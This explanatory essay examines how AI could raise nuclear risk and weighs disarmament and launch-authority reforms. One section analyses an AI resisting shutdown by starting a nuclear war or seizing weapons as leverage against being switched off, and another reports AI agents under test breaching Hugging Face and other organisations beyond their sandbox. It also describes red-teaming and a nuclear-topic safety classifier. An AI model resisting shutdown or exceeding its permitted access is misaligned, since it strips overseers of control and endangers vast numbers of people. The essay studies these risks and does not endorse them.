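Air gaps can fail. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control network was isolated, probably because someone carried the worm in on a portable drive. But Stuxnet only had to make machines run badly, while a false launch order would also have to contain secret codes that match the cards in the crews' safes. Jamming or confusing a command system is therefore much easier than firing a weapon through it, but confusion during a crisis is still dangerous.

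Nuclear systems may also become less isolated as armed forces connect more of their systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across all its forces and use AI to interpret the data. One of the plan's five priorities is to connect nuclear command and control to the network, and a later version extends the network to allies. The specialists at the workshop worried that AI built for ordinary military work could spread into nuclear work through such links, even if nobody intended it.

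AI could also make skilled attackers more common. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at a later meeting expected agents to lower the cost of sophisticated cyberattacks, even if the agents could work alone only for short periods. They also expected it to become harder to tell who was responsible for an attack. In a crisis, a government might then blame its main rival for an intrusion by a criminal or a runaway program. AI also helps defenders, and Scharre and Depp name the cybersecurity of nuclear command as one area where the Pentagon is still adding AI. Nobody outside these programmes can tell whether AI is helping attackers or defenders more.

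In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The evaluation group METR reported the Hugging Face break-in that August. These breaches are not evidence of access to nuclear command, where an intruder would also have to cross an air gap, obtain secret codes and get human crews to act. But the Hugging Face case shows that a developer can be wrong about how well it has isolated a system.

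Automating a launch would remove some of these protections, because an intruder would have fewer people to fool. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hacking an automated launch system could be catastrophic, according to *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, Fakti's summary of their article.

Experts have long disagreed about how much to trust the barriers to a launch caused by AI. In workshops that RAND held before ChatGPT existed, some participants thought that AI able to upset the nuclear balance was too hard to build. Others thought such AI was possible and wanted to keep AI out of every aspect of nuclear war. A third group worried mainly that an enemy would trick the AI, however capable it was. The first view has become harder to defend as AI has improved.

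Nuclear-armed states have usually been confident in their safety procedures. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that this confidence depends on assumptions that AI may undermine, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She wants failsafe reviews, which many nuclear experts favour, to cover AI as well. Her argument is a good reason to check the barriers again, but it doesn't show that any of them has failed.

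### Helping someone new to build a weapon

A state or group without nuclear weapons would first have to make or steal one. The main barrier is still getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't provide. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear bombs, more than 80 per cent of the money went on producing these materials and about 4 per cent on the laboratory that designed the weapons.

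AI can still save time for people who have the materials or could produce them. A state with its own nuclear industry would probably gain more than a terrorist group, because it already has engineers and plants. Shaw and colleagues include proliferation and nuclear terrorism among the three main risks their interviewees raised. They conclude that new technology undermines confidence that outsiders can find secret weapons programmes, but they also expect it to help arms control. For example, inspectors could use AI to search satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden plant.

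A new arsenal would raise the risk of a launch indirectly, by adding another government that could misread a warning or lose control of a weapon, probably with less experience and fewer safeguards than the existing nuclear powers. A terrorist group with a bomb would be more dangerous in one respect, because it might have no territory to threaten in return.

AI companies and the US government try to keep models from giving this kind of help. Anthropic first worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's warheads, on "red-teaming", which means trying to get dangerous answers out of a model to find its weaknesses. The two then worked with national laboratories on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. It should classify a student's question about how reactors work as harmless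 and a request for help with a weapon as concerning.

According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. The list matters because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is secret. The developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, so they did not need to use private conversations, and the NNSA checked the results. The classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in early tests. Anthropic now uses it on conversations with its Claude models and has said it will share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers can copy it.

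At 96 per cent accuracy, the classifier would misjudge about 12 of 300 prompts. That is encouraging for an early test, but real users write in far more varied ways, and some will disguise what they want. False alarms are also a problem, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. If the classifier wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of harmless nuclear conversations, every million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers might struggle to spot a real threat among these.

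The classifier also can't protect a model that people run on their own computers. Many capable models are free to download, and others could be stolen. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting thought security at leading AI companies was lagging behind the strategic value of their models. These gaps make controlling uranium and plutonium more important, because that works whichever model someone uses.

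### Would a misaligned system aim for nuclear war?

Overcoming these barriers would take a lot of effort, so it matters whether a misaligned system would have any reason to try. Today's AI systems run in data centres that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and maintenance staff. New chips depend on factories and suppliers in several countries. A large nuclear war would destroy much of this, and survivors would have more urgent work than repairing computers.

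Almost any long-term aim, from making money to proving theorems, is easier to pursue with working computers. So even if nuclear weapons were the easiest way for a hostile AI to kill people, using them would usually defeat the AI's own purpose by destroying computers it could use.

The exceptions depend on what the system expects to happen otherwise. Let *p* be the chance that it can keep pursuing its aim if there is no war, and *s* the chance that it can do so after one. If nothing else matters to the system, starting a war helps only if

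*s* > *p*

Normally *p* is much larger. But suppose engineers are about to shut the system down, so *p* is only 1 per cent. A war would then serve the system's aim better if it interrupted the engineers and left the system a 5 per cent chance of continuing on some distant computer. This is an extreme case, because a system capable of starting a nuclear war could probably avoid shutdown less destructively, such as by copying itself elsewhere.

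Some goals don't require an AI system to survive. For example, a military program whose only goal is to destroy as many enemy missile launchers as possible before midnight doesn't need electricity after that. The program need not be hostile to people in general. A rushed officer might have left out the requirement to avoid nuclear escalation.

If robots could one day run power stations and chip factories, an AI system that controlled the robots would depend less on people and so lose less from a nuclear war. A war confined to one region might leave most of the world's data centres working. A system might also seek control of nuclear weapons to threaten anyone who tried to switch it off, without planning to use them.

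Someone who wants mass death might use an AI system to cause a nuclear launch, even if the system has no such aim of its own. In that case, better training to refuse harmful requests would help more than any argument about self-preservation.

An AI system that depended on human industry might have reason to stop a nuclear war. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, someone raised the possibility of an AI agent taking over and preventing a launch. That might save millions of lives, but a government that suspected its missiles wouldn't fire could no longer rely on deterrence, and might rush to build replacements.

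This reasoning depends on an AI system's aims, which engineers can't yet identify reliably. The system's need for electricity and people is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the system away from launch functions.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led the 2025 study with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

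For the nuclear scenario, they considered AI that a government had deliberately put into its decision chain, AI that deceived leaders, and AI that took control without permission. The last case was set in a future with weak safeguards, where they expected a system to act through computer networks rather than physical equipment. They also set aside all the barriers and asked what would happen if an AI system could fire all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads.

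They concluded that humanity would probably survive, and found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the system chose the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

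They were less confident about the other threats. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team couldn't rule out extinction from engineered diseases followed by attacks on isolated survivors. They also thought mass-produced greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable, though they weren't sure how AI would help anyone do it.

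RAND's study identified four things an AI system would need to cause extinction. A single nuclear launch would require less, as the right-hand column suggests. That column is inferred from the routes described above and is not part of the study.

| What extinction would require, according to RAND | Would one launch require it? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing human extinction | No, any aim that a launch would serve is enough |
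| Control over key physical systems, such as the means of launching weapons | Only if the system can't get people to launch |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Probably, unless it already has launch functions |
| The ability to keep going without people to maintain it | No |

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed that it can scheme and deceive. But he stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

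The conclusion about nuclear weapons agrees with the famine modelling, in which even the largest war leaves enough food for more than a billion people. It also holds up fairly well against the objection that three researchers can't foresee what a superintelligent system would think of, because such a system couldn't make 12,000 warheads as destructive as a million. The objection is stronger against any claim that AI could never cause a launch, since the system might find a way past codes and air gaps that the researchers missed.

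The study also sets a very high threshold. A war that killed five billion people would not count as extinction, so someone could accept everything in the nuclear scenario and still regard AI-caused nuclear war as one of the worst dangers. The study warns that a drastically smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker might combine methods, for instance by spreading an engineered disease and then firing nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived it.

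## Would cutting nuclear arsenals make AI less dangerous?

RAND's team found no plausible way for AI to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. In Scientific American, its leader, Michael Vermeer, still recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, along with restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, to lower the risk of extinction from any cause. Some campaigners and essayists go further, arguing that AI is itself a reason to cut arsenals and that governments should do so before AI becomes more capable.

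### An early catastrophe with existing weapons

The essay *When Bits Split Atoms* argues that an AI catastrophe would probably come early and involve weapons that already exist. It therefore recommends cutting the world's warheads below the number that could cause a nuclear winter, although scientists disagree about that number.

Much depends on how capable an AI system is when it becomes a threat. A system only just able to cause a catastrophe would probably not have invented its own weapon, so it would have to use existing ones. A far more capable system might not need nuclear weapons.

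But a system too limited to invent a weapon may also be too limited to forge a launch order or break into an air-gapped system. Early AI seems more likely to cause a nuclear war by misleading people, and today's chatbots can already mislead people by accident.

The essay estimates the chance of a harmful AGI in three steps.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| No nuclear war happens first | 65% |
| People build AGI | 50% |
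| The AGI is harmful | 50% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

or about 16 per cent. All three numbers are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Someone who thought an AGI had a 10 per cent chance of being harmful would get about 3 per cent. The essay's 16 per cent is higher than either group's forecast of an AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, though "harmful" could mean something much milder.

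The essay's 65 per cent figure implies a 35 per cent chance of nuclear war before AGI, more than twice the chance of a harmful AGI. On these numbers, preventing a nuclear war that doesn't involve AGI is the better reason to cut arsenals. But 35 per cent looks high if it means a war large enough to stop AI research, since Metaculus users gave a 29 per cent chance of even a single nuclear detonation in war before 2050.

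Preventing that war would also make people more likely to reach AGI. If disarmament removed the whole 35 per cent risk of war, the chance of a harmful AGI would rise from 16 to 25 per cent. That figure doesn't account for any harm the AGI could no longer do without nuclear weapons. The chance of one disaster or the other would still fall by about half, from 51 to 25 per cent.

### The Chicago and Rome declarations

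In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) held that only eliminating nuclear weapons would end the risk, but it mostly asked for smaller steps. It called on Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, China to begin talks about its growing arsenal, and all three to forgo massive spending on missile defence. On AI, it asked nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control and allow more time for decisions.

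A second assembly met at the Pope's summer residence near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026. The organisers of the Chicago meeting initiated it with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counts more than 200 participants, including religious leaders, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report that the participants adopted the Rome Declaration and that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed it. The attendance of AI company staff doesn't mean that their employers endorsed the declaration.

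The declaration, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles.

| Principle | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Disarming the next arms race | Share the benefits of AI and hold back its most destabilising uses |
| Responsible development | Publish the principles that guide AI models, make developers liable, and ban fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor and halt |
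| Responsible use | Keep launch decisions away from automated systems, ban reckless use of AI in nuclear command by treaty, and hold failsafe reviews |
| Responsible governance | Set up shared mechanisms that would allow a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI |
| Responsible leadership | Educate young people about these dangers and give them a part in dealing with them |
| Nuclear disarmament | Negotiate the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed timetable |

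The participants want to eliminate nuclear weapons, while the essay proposes only a low limit on their number. They also want to slow AI and reduce arsenals at the same time, rather than finish disarmament first. The Chicago group had conceded that fear of nuclear war helped maintain some stability between states. The Rome text rejects the idea that fear can provide lasting security. Neither declaration gives a date for elimination.

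Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, argued more directly from AI to disarmament. She said states are already building AI into nuclear systems, nobody can reverse this, and "we must eliminate nuclear weapons". But a government that refused to take AI out of its warning system would hardly agree to give up its missiles. Her argument works better if it is about inspection, because foreign inspectors can count missiles but can't easily confirm that a rival has removed software.

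Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), took a similar position in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. She thinks it isn't enough for a person to make the final decision to launch, because people are poor at supervising automated systems and because AI would leave leaders less time to decide even if it were used only in sensors. In her view, regulating the risks of new technology will never be enough while nuclear weapons exist. She wants every government to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has done so.

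Parke also wants these states to immediately stop spending on new weapons, even when the aim is to protect arsenals against cyberattack. She calls such efforts "fundamentally futile". This is the weakest part of her case, because arsenals will exist for years even if disarmament begins tomorrow, and neglecting their security would make them more dangerous in the meantime. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed thought failsafe reviews alone could cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth.

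Nikita Gryazin criticised the Rome Declaration on more practical grounds in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary that gives his own views. He agrees that the nuclear and AI races are connected but thinks they need different instruments. States can count warheads and eventually eliminate them, while AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces already use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations.

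Gryazin wants governments to start with measures that don't need a treaty, since disarmament talks are blocked. States could tell one another how they keep people in control, announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree on how to communicate after an AI-related incident. His model is the Vienna Document, under which governments in Europe and beyond exchange military information and give notice of large manoeuvres. Such measures could prevent some misunderstandings long before any warheads are dismantled. But if they failed, they wouldn't limit the scale of a war, so they complement disarmament rather than replace it.

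### What else could cause the catastrophe?

Without nuclear weapons, a hostile AI or someone using one might turn to an engineered disease. Let *q* be the share of AI catastrophes that would involve nuclear weapons if states kept them. Let *s* be the chance that, without them, some other means would cause a comparable catastrophe. Complete disarmament would then prevent a share

*q* × (1 − *s*)

of all AI catastrophes. Nobody has measured *q* or *s*, so the values in the next table are only illustrative. The last column applies the result to the essay's 16 per cent, treating every harmful AGI as a catastrophe.

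| *q* | *s* | Share of AI catastrophes prevented | Cut in the essay's 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | 5 percentage points |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 6% | 1 percentage point |

In both rows, nuclear weapons are the most common means of catastrophe, but disarmament helps five times as much in the first. Supporters of disarmament therefore need to show that the alternatives are much harder, not just that nuclear weapons are the easiest means.

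That is easier for accidents than for attacks. If officers believe a false warning, nobody is looking for a way to kill millions of people, so no other weapon would take the place of the missiles and *s* is close to zero. A terrorist or a hostile AI would look for a substitute. Suppose that mistakes account for 40 per cent of all AI catastrophes and deliberate nuclear attacks for another 20 per cent, with *s* at 0 for the mistakes and 0.9 for the attacks. Disarmament would then prevent

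0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

or 42 per cent of AI catastrophes, almost all of them mistakes. People who mainly fear faulty software and overconfident officials therefore have a better reason to want disarmament than people who mainly fear a hostile superintelligence.

The answer also depends on how severe the catastrophe is. Vermeer's findings suggest that *q* is very small for extinction, because his team thought an attacker would need diseases or greenhouse gases to kill everyone. But *q* could be large for a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people, since existing arsenals could do that today.

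Vermeer's recommendations also reinforce one another. With *q* at 0.6, if better defences against disease lowered *s* from 0.9 to 0.5, the benefit of disarmament would rise from 6 to 30 per cent.

The formula covers complete disarmament, but the essay's proposal is only a ceiling on warheads. With 500 warheads left in the world, a false alarm could still lead to a launch, so a ceiling would limit the size of a war more than its likelihood.

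The effect of cuts also depends on which warheads are eliminated. Dismantling the world's roughly 2,440 retired warheads would lower the global total by a fifth without changing what a deceived president could order at short notice. Eliminating the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert would lower the total by slightly less but do far more to prevent a mistaken launch.

### Are small arsenals easier to destroy?

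Critics of deep cuts worry that a small arsenal would tempt an enemy to strike first, especially if AI made missiles easier to find. Suppose that each of a country's missile launchers has a 2 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack, independently of the others. With 400 launchers, the chance that none survives is

0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

With 20 launchers, it is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The attacker would almost certainly fail to destroy all of the larger force, but would have a two-in-three chance of destroying all of the smaller one.

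The calculation assumes the attacker still has plenty of warheads, which wouldn't be true if both sides had cut. Suppose each side has 200 warheads, and an attacker needs two to be confident of destroying one missile silo. If each side's warheads are on 200 separate missiles, the attacker would need 400 warheads, twice as many as it has. If they are on 20 missiles with ten warheads each, the attacker could destroy all 20 with 40 warheads and have 160 left. Firing first would therefore give an advantage only in the second case, even though the arsenals are the same size in both.

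Missile defence also matters more when arsenals are small. A system that can stop 20 missiles is almost useless against 400 but could defeat a force of 20. The restraint on missile defence that the Chicago declaration requests is therefore nearly a precondition for deep cuts.

Cuts can also make the remaining weapons more exposed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that 400 of America's deployed warheads are on land-based missiles, 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe. If the United States scrapped its land-based missiles, an enemy could concentrate on a few bases and the submarines at sea instead of having to destroy 400 scattered silos as well. But the land-based missiles also put the most pressure on a president to launch on warning, because they can't be hidden. Whether scrapping them would make the country safer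 depends largely on how well submarines stay hidden, and they seem likely to stay hidden for at least the next few decades.

Some countries already rely on small arsenals. According to Kristensen and colleagues, only Russia and the United States see a need for more than a few hundred warheads. Britain has 225 usable warheads and France has 290, mostly for submarines. Both are allied with the United States, which makes it easier for them to rely on a small arsenal. China also managed with a small arsenal for decades but is now expanding it. Kristensen and Korda think that China has recently deployed a few warheads to strengthen its ability to retaliate, which suggests that its leaders have become less confident in a small force kept mostly in storage.

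The objection is a good reason for states to be careful about how they design a small force and in what order they make cuts. It gives little support to keeping arsenals of 4,000 warheads, most of which are in storage and would be slow to use after an attack.

### A check on whoever leads in AI

Nuclear weapons might also protect other countries from the first state to build AGI. Goldstein and Salib think such a state could be tempted to attack its rivals before they caught up. It might have the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists working on drones, hypersonic missiles and biological weapons. The threat of nuclear retaliation could deter it, but if everyone had disarmed, it might have nothing to fear.

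This protection has limits even if deterrence holds. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and they expect a country with AGI to start more proxy wars. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy adds that nuclear deterrence doesn't end coercion or the risk of outright war. Deterrence also mainly protects the nine states that have nuclear weapons and their closest allies. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria would have to hope that a nuclear-armed state considered their independence worth a nuclear war.

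The check matters most if AGI is powerful enough to win an ordinary war easily but not powerful enough to find and destroy a nuclear arsenal. If it is weaker than that, other states can defend themselves without nuclear weapons. If it is stronger, their nuclear weapons won't protect them.

Keeping the weapons also carries a risk. Suppose that a disarmed world would have a 10 per cent chance of one state using AGI to dominate the rest by 2045, and that nuclear weapons would halve it. Both figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of either. With these figures, keeping the weapons would reduce the chance of domination by 5 percentage points, which matches the 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 given by Williams and colleagues' experts. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 1 per cent, which makes keeping the weapons look better. Severity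 also matters, because permanent domination could be an existential catastrophe, while a war that killed ten million people would not be one.

This is the hardest objection to answer for anyone who wants complete elimination. It is much less of a problem for the essay's proposal, because even a few dozen warheads that were certain to survive could deter an invasion. The Rome participants could reply that a coordinated slowdown would stop any country from getting far enough ahead to dominate the others. But the slowdown would have to bind every leading AI state and last as long as the world stayed disarmed.

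### Checking that the warheads are gone

Russia and the United States have a lot of practice verifying limits on missiles. Before New START inspections stopped, they had completed 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues. But the inspectors checked missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them. They didn't have to count every warhead in storage, which a treaty limiting the total number of warheads would require.

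Cheating also matters more as the limit falls. If a country secretly kept 50 warheads above a limit of 1,550, it would exceed the limit by about 3 per cent. With a limit of 100, it would exceed it by 50 per cent. If every other country had given up its nuclear weapons, it would be the only nuclear power. A state that was ahead in AI might find it especially easy to hide extra warheads, for example by planting false data in its rivals' monitoring systems.

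Destroying warheads doesn't remove the means to make more. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores and perhaps 4,000 other major warhead components from weapons it has dismantled. "Irreversible" elimination would mean disposing of these parts too, or placing them under international guard.

AI could also help inspectors verify the cuts, and verification was on the agenda at Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). But each side would still have to trust that the other hadn't fooled the software.

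For now, states' nuclear arsenals are becoming harder to monitor. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, Russia and the United States stopped exchanging public data on their deployed forces in 2023, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.

Speaking for the Arms Control Association at the Rome assembly, Kimball proposed an easier first step. He called on the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises to freeze their numbers of strategic launchers (long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers). Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France together have about 96. Countries could check most of this with satellites and other national intelligence, without inspectors. A freeze wouldn't remove any warheads, and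 countries could still fit more to existing missiles, but it could stop the worst of a new arms race while they negotiated.

### Will rivals disarm?

Nuclear-armed states are moving away from cuts. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads has risen by 473 since its low point in 2017. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) cites ICAN's estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states spent a record $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, including $69.2 billion by the United States. Now that New START no longer limits them, Russia and the United States could each add several hundred stored warheads to their existing missiles and bombers.

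The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, as the previous two had. Kimball says the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently.

Rivals have cut their arsenals quickly before. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded within days with similar promises. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 to 13,708 warheads in a single year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). But the Cold War was ending, and Soviet leaders had strong reasons to bring scattered weapons under control before their country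 broke up. No comparable change in relations is under way between Russia, China and the United States. Nobody verified the Soviet and Russian withdrawals, and critics of informal cuts still cite this as a flaw.

A state can make some cuts without waiting for its rivals. The United States has about 1,930 usable warheads in reserve and could retire many of them while keeping the submarines that let it retaliate. It could also retire some of its alert missiles, which would reduce the number its own officers could fire by mistake. Neither step would protect it from a Russian mistake, and giving up all its weapons unilaterally would leave it exposed to a rival that kept some. Unilateral cuts can therefore make a small start on the essay's programme, but only an agreement could bring world totals near its ceiling.

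### Is there time?

Disarming before AI becomes dangerous also depends on how fast countries can take warheads apart. The Department of Energy published the American rates from 1994 to 2023, while the Russian range is an estimate by Kristensen and colleagues. The last column divides each country's total (5,042 warheads for the United States and 5,420 for Russia) by its yearly rate.

| Rate | Warheads a year | Years to dismantle them all |
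|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 69 | 73 |
| United States, average 2019–2023 | 175 | 29 |
| United States, average 1994–2023 | 403 | 13 |
| United States, 1995 (the peak) | 1,393 | 4 |
| Russia, low estimate | 50 | 108 |
| Russia, high estimate | 200 | 27 |

The number of warheads the United States dismantled in 2023 was the lowest since 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* suggests that dismantlement has become a lower priority. One plant, Pantex in Texas, assembles and disassembles all American warheads, so building and refurbishing weapons may compete with dismantling them. Dismantling the 400 warheads of one type, the W84, took about 15 years. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than Russia and the United States dismantle old ones.

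Forecasts for AI vary widely. In March 2025, Goldstein and Salib called nuclear deterrence under AGI one of the most important questions for the next two to five years, which points to 2027 to 2030. Clarke reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". The AI experts in the 2022 tournament placed almost all the danger after 2030, but they answered before ChatGPT was released.

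At the 2023 rate, the United States would dismantle about 276 warheads from 2027 to the end of 2030, fewer than the number already retired and awaiting dismantlement. By the end of 2050, it would have dismantled about 1,660. At the 1995 rate, it could dismantle its whole arsenal in four years, but it would need the staff and equipment, and a political decision that no recent president has come close to making.

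The danger from AI could fall sooner than the pace of dismantlement suggests, though. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a retired warhead has been removed from its missile or aircraft and doesn't work, so neither a deceived president nor a hostile AI could fire it at short notice. The United States took 5,300 warheads out of its stockpile in the year after Bush's announcement, almost four times the most it has dismantled in any year on record since 1994. At that speed, all 3,700 of its usable warheads could leave service in under nine months. A government could reverse the decision, but rebuilding the force would take time and other countries might notice.

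Negotiations would probably take much longer than the physical work. New START gave Russia and the United States seven years to make fairly modest cuts, and an agreement among nine states would be far more complicated. If dangerous AI arrives by 2030, deep cuts in all nine arsenals before then look very unlikely. If it arrives around 2050, there is enough time for large cuts, provided governments change course soon. A coordinated AI slowdown would give them more time, but several of the governments now expanding or modernising their arsenals would have to agree to it.

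## Would limiting who can order a launch, and how quickly, help?

A president could change the rules for launching nuclear weapons in a day, whereas dismantling the American arsenal would take years. Changing the rules therefore appeals to people who expect dangerous AI soon. Some proposals would require more people to agree to a launch, and others would slow it down. Most of those requiring more people to agree make an exception for retaliation, which would also exempt a president who launched because a false warning convinced him that the country was under attack.

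### How one person came to decide

Sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear use. Knight-Boyle shows that President Truman had little to do with the orders for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The July 1945 directive, approved by the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, told the air force to keep dropping bombs as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, the head of the bomb project reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff replied that nobody should use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

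In 1948 President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the atomic bombs because he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president decides whether to use them.

The usual justification today for letting one person order a launch is that one person can retaliate faster than several. In the late 1940s, the American bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it needed two hours, and land-based missiles can now fire two minutes after an order arrives.

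No American statute specifies who may order the use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 only authorizes the president to transfer weapons to the armed forces, not to order their use. In practice, that authority rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, and it is unclear which of these powers covers a nuclear first strike.

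Officers must refuse an illegal order, such as one that would kill civilians out of all proportion to its military purpose. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Missile crews couldn't judge whether an order was legal, because the launch message doesn't include the president's reasons.

Officials have sometimes improvised checks on a president's power to order a launch. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to bring any launch order to him or the secretary of state. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, told commanders to call him if they received a launch order. Neither man had clear legal authority to stop a launch.

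According to Wellerstein, practically every nuclear-armed state lets a single leader decide whether to launch, but the arrangements differ. In Russia the president decides. Analysts believe the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have command briefcases, but outsiders don't know whether an order needs more than one of them. In China the chairman of the Central Military Commission decides, but most warheads are in storage, so carrying out an order would take more people and time. Britain's prime minister also decides alone, but leaves a sealed letter on each missile submarine for its commander to open if an attack has destroyed the government.

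### Predelegation

A letter like that can amount to predelegation, or advance permission to launch, depending on what it says. The United States once went much further. In 1956 President Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they couldn't contact him in time. Two years later, an adviser warned President Kennedy that a subordinate "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

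Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised them in 1968, after every adviser at the meeting recommended it. The last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992. By then, better warning systems and communications had made predelegation less useful. A former head of Strategic Command told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually decided the risks outweighed the benefits.

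Predelegation gives anyone trying to cause a launch more people to deceive. Suppose that ten commanders have such permission, and that a well-made deception has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each of them, independently of the others. The chance of fooling at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

or ten times the chance of fooling one commander.

A state that brought back predelegation because it feared an AI-assisted attack on its leaders would also make itself easier to trick. An intruder needs secret codes to forge a presidential order, but might convince a commander that Washington has been destroyed just by jamming communications and planting a false report of an attack.

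### Whose consent would a launch need?

In *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lisbeth Gronlund, a nuclear policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that two other people should have to agree to any nuclear attack the president orders, even when missiles seem to be on their way. They would be the next two in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Only the president could order a launch, but either of the other two could veto it.

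The federal emergency agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession and can contact them securely, so Gronlund thinks the Pentagon could brief all three at once. If it couldn't reach the other two, the decision could revert to the president alone. She also considers giving the veto to two cabinet members, such as the secretaries of state and defence, but prefers people already in line by law to become commander in chief.

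Suppose a president decides to launch because of a false warning, and each of the other two has a 50 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the other. The chance that neither objects is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule would stop three out of four mistaken launches. It would stop far fewer if all three trusted the same briefing, produced by the same faulty software. Gronlund's plan would work better against AI errors if at least one of the three had advisers with a separate source of information.

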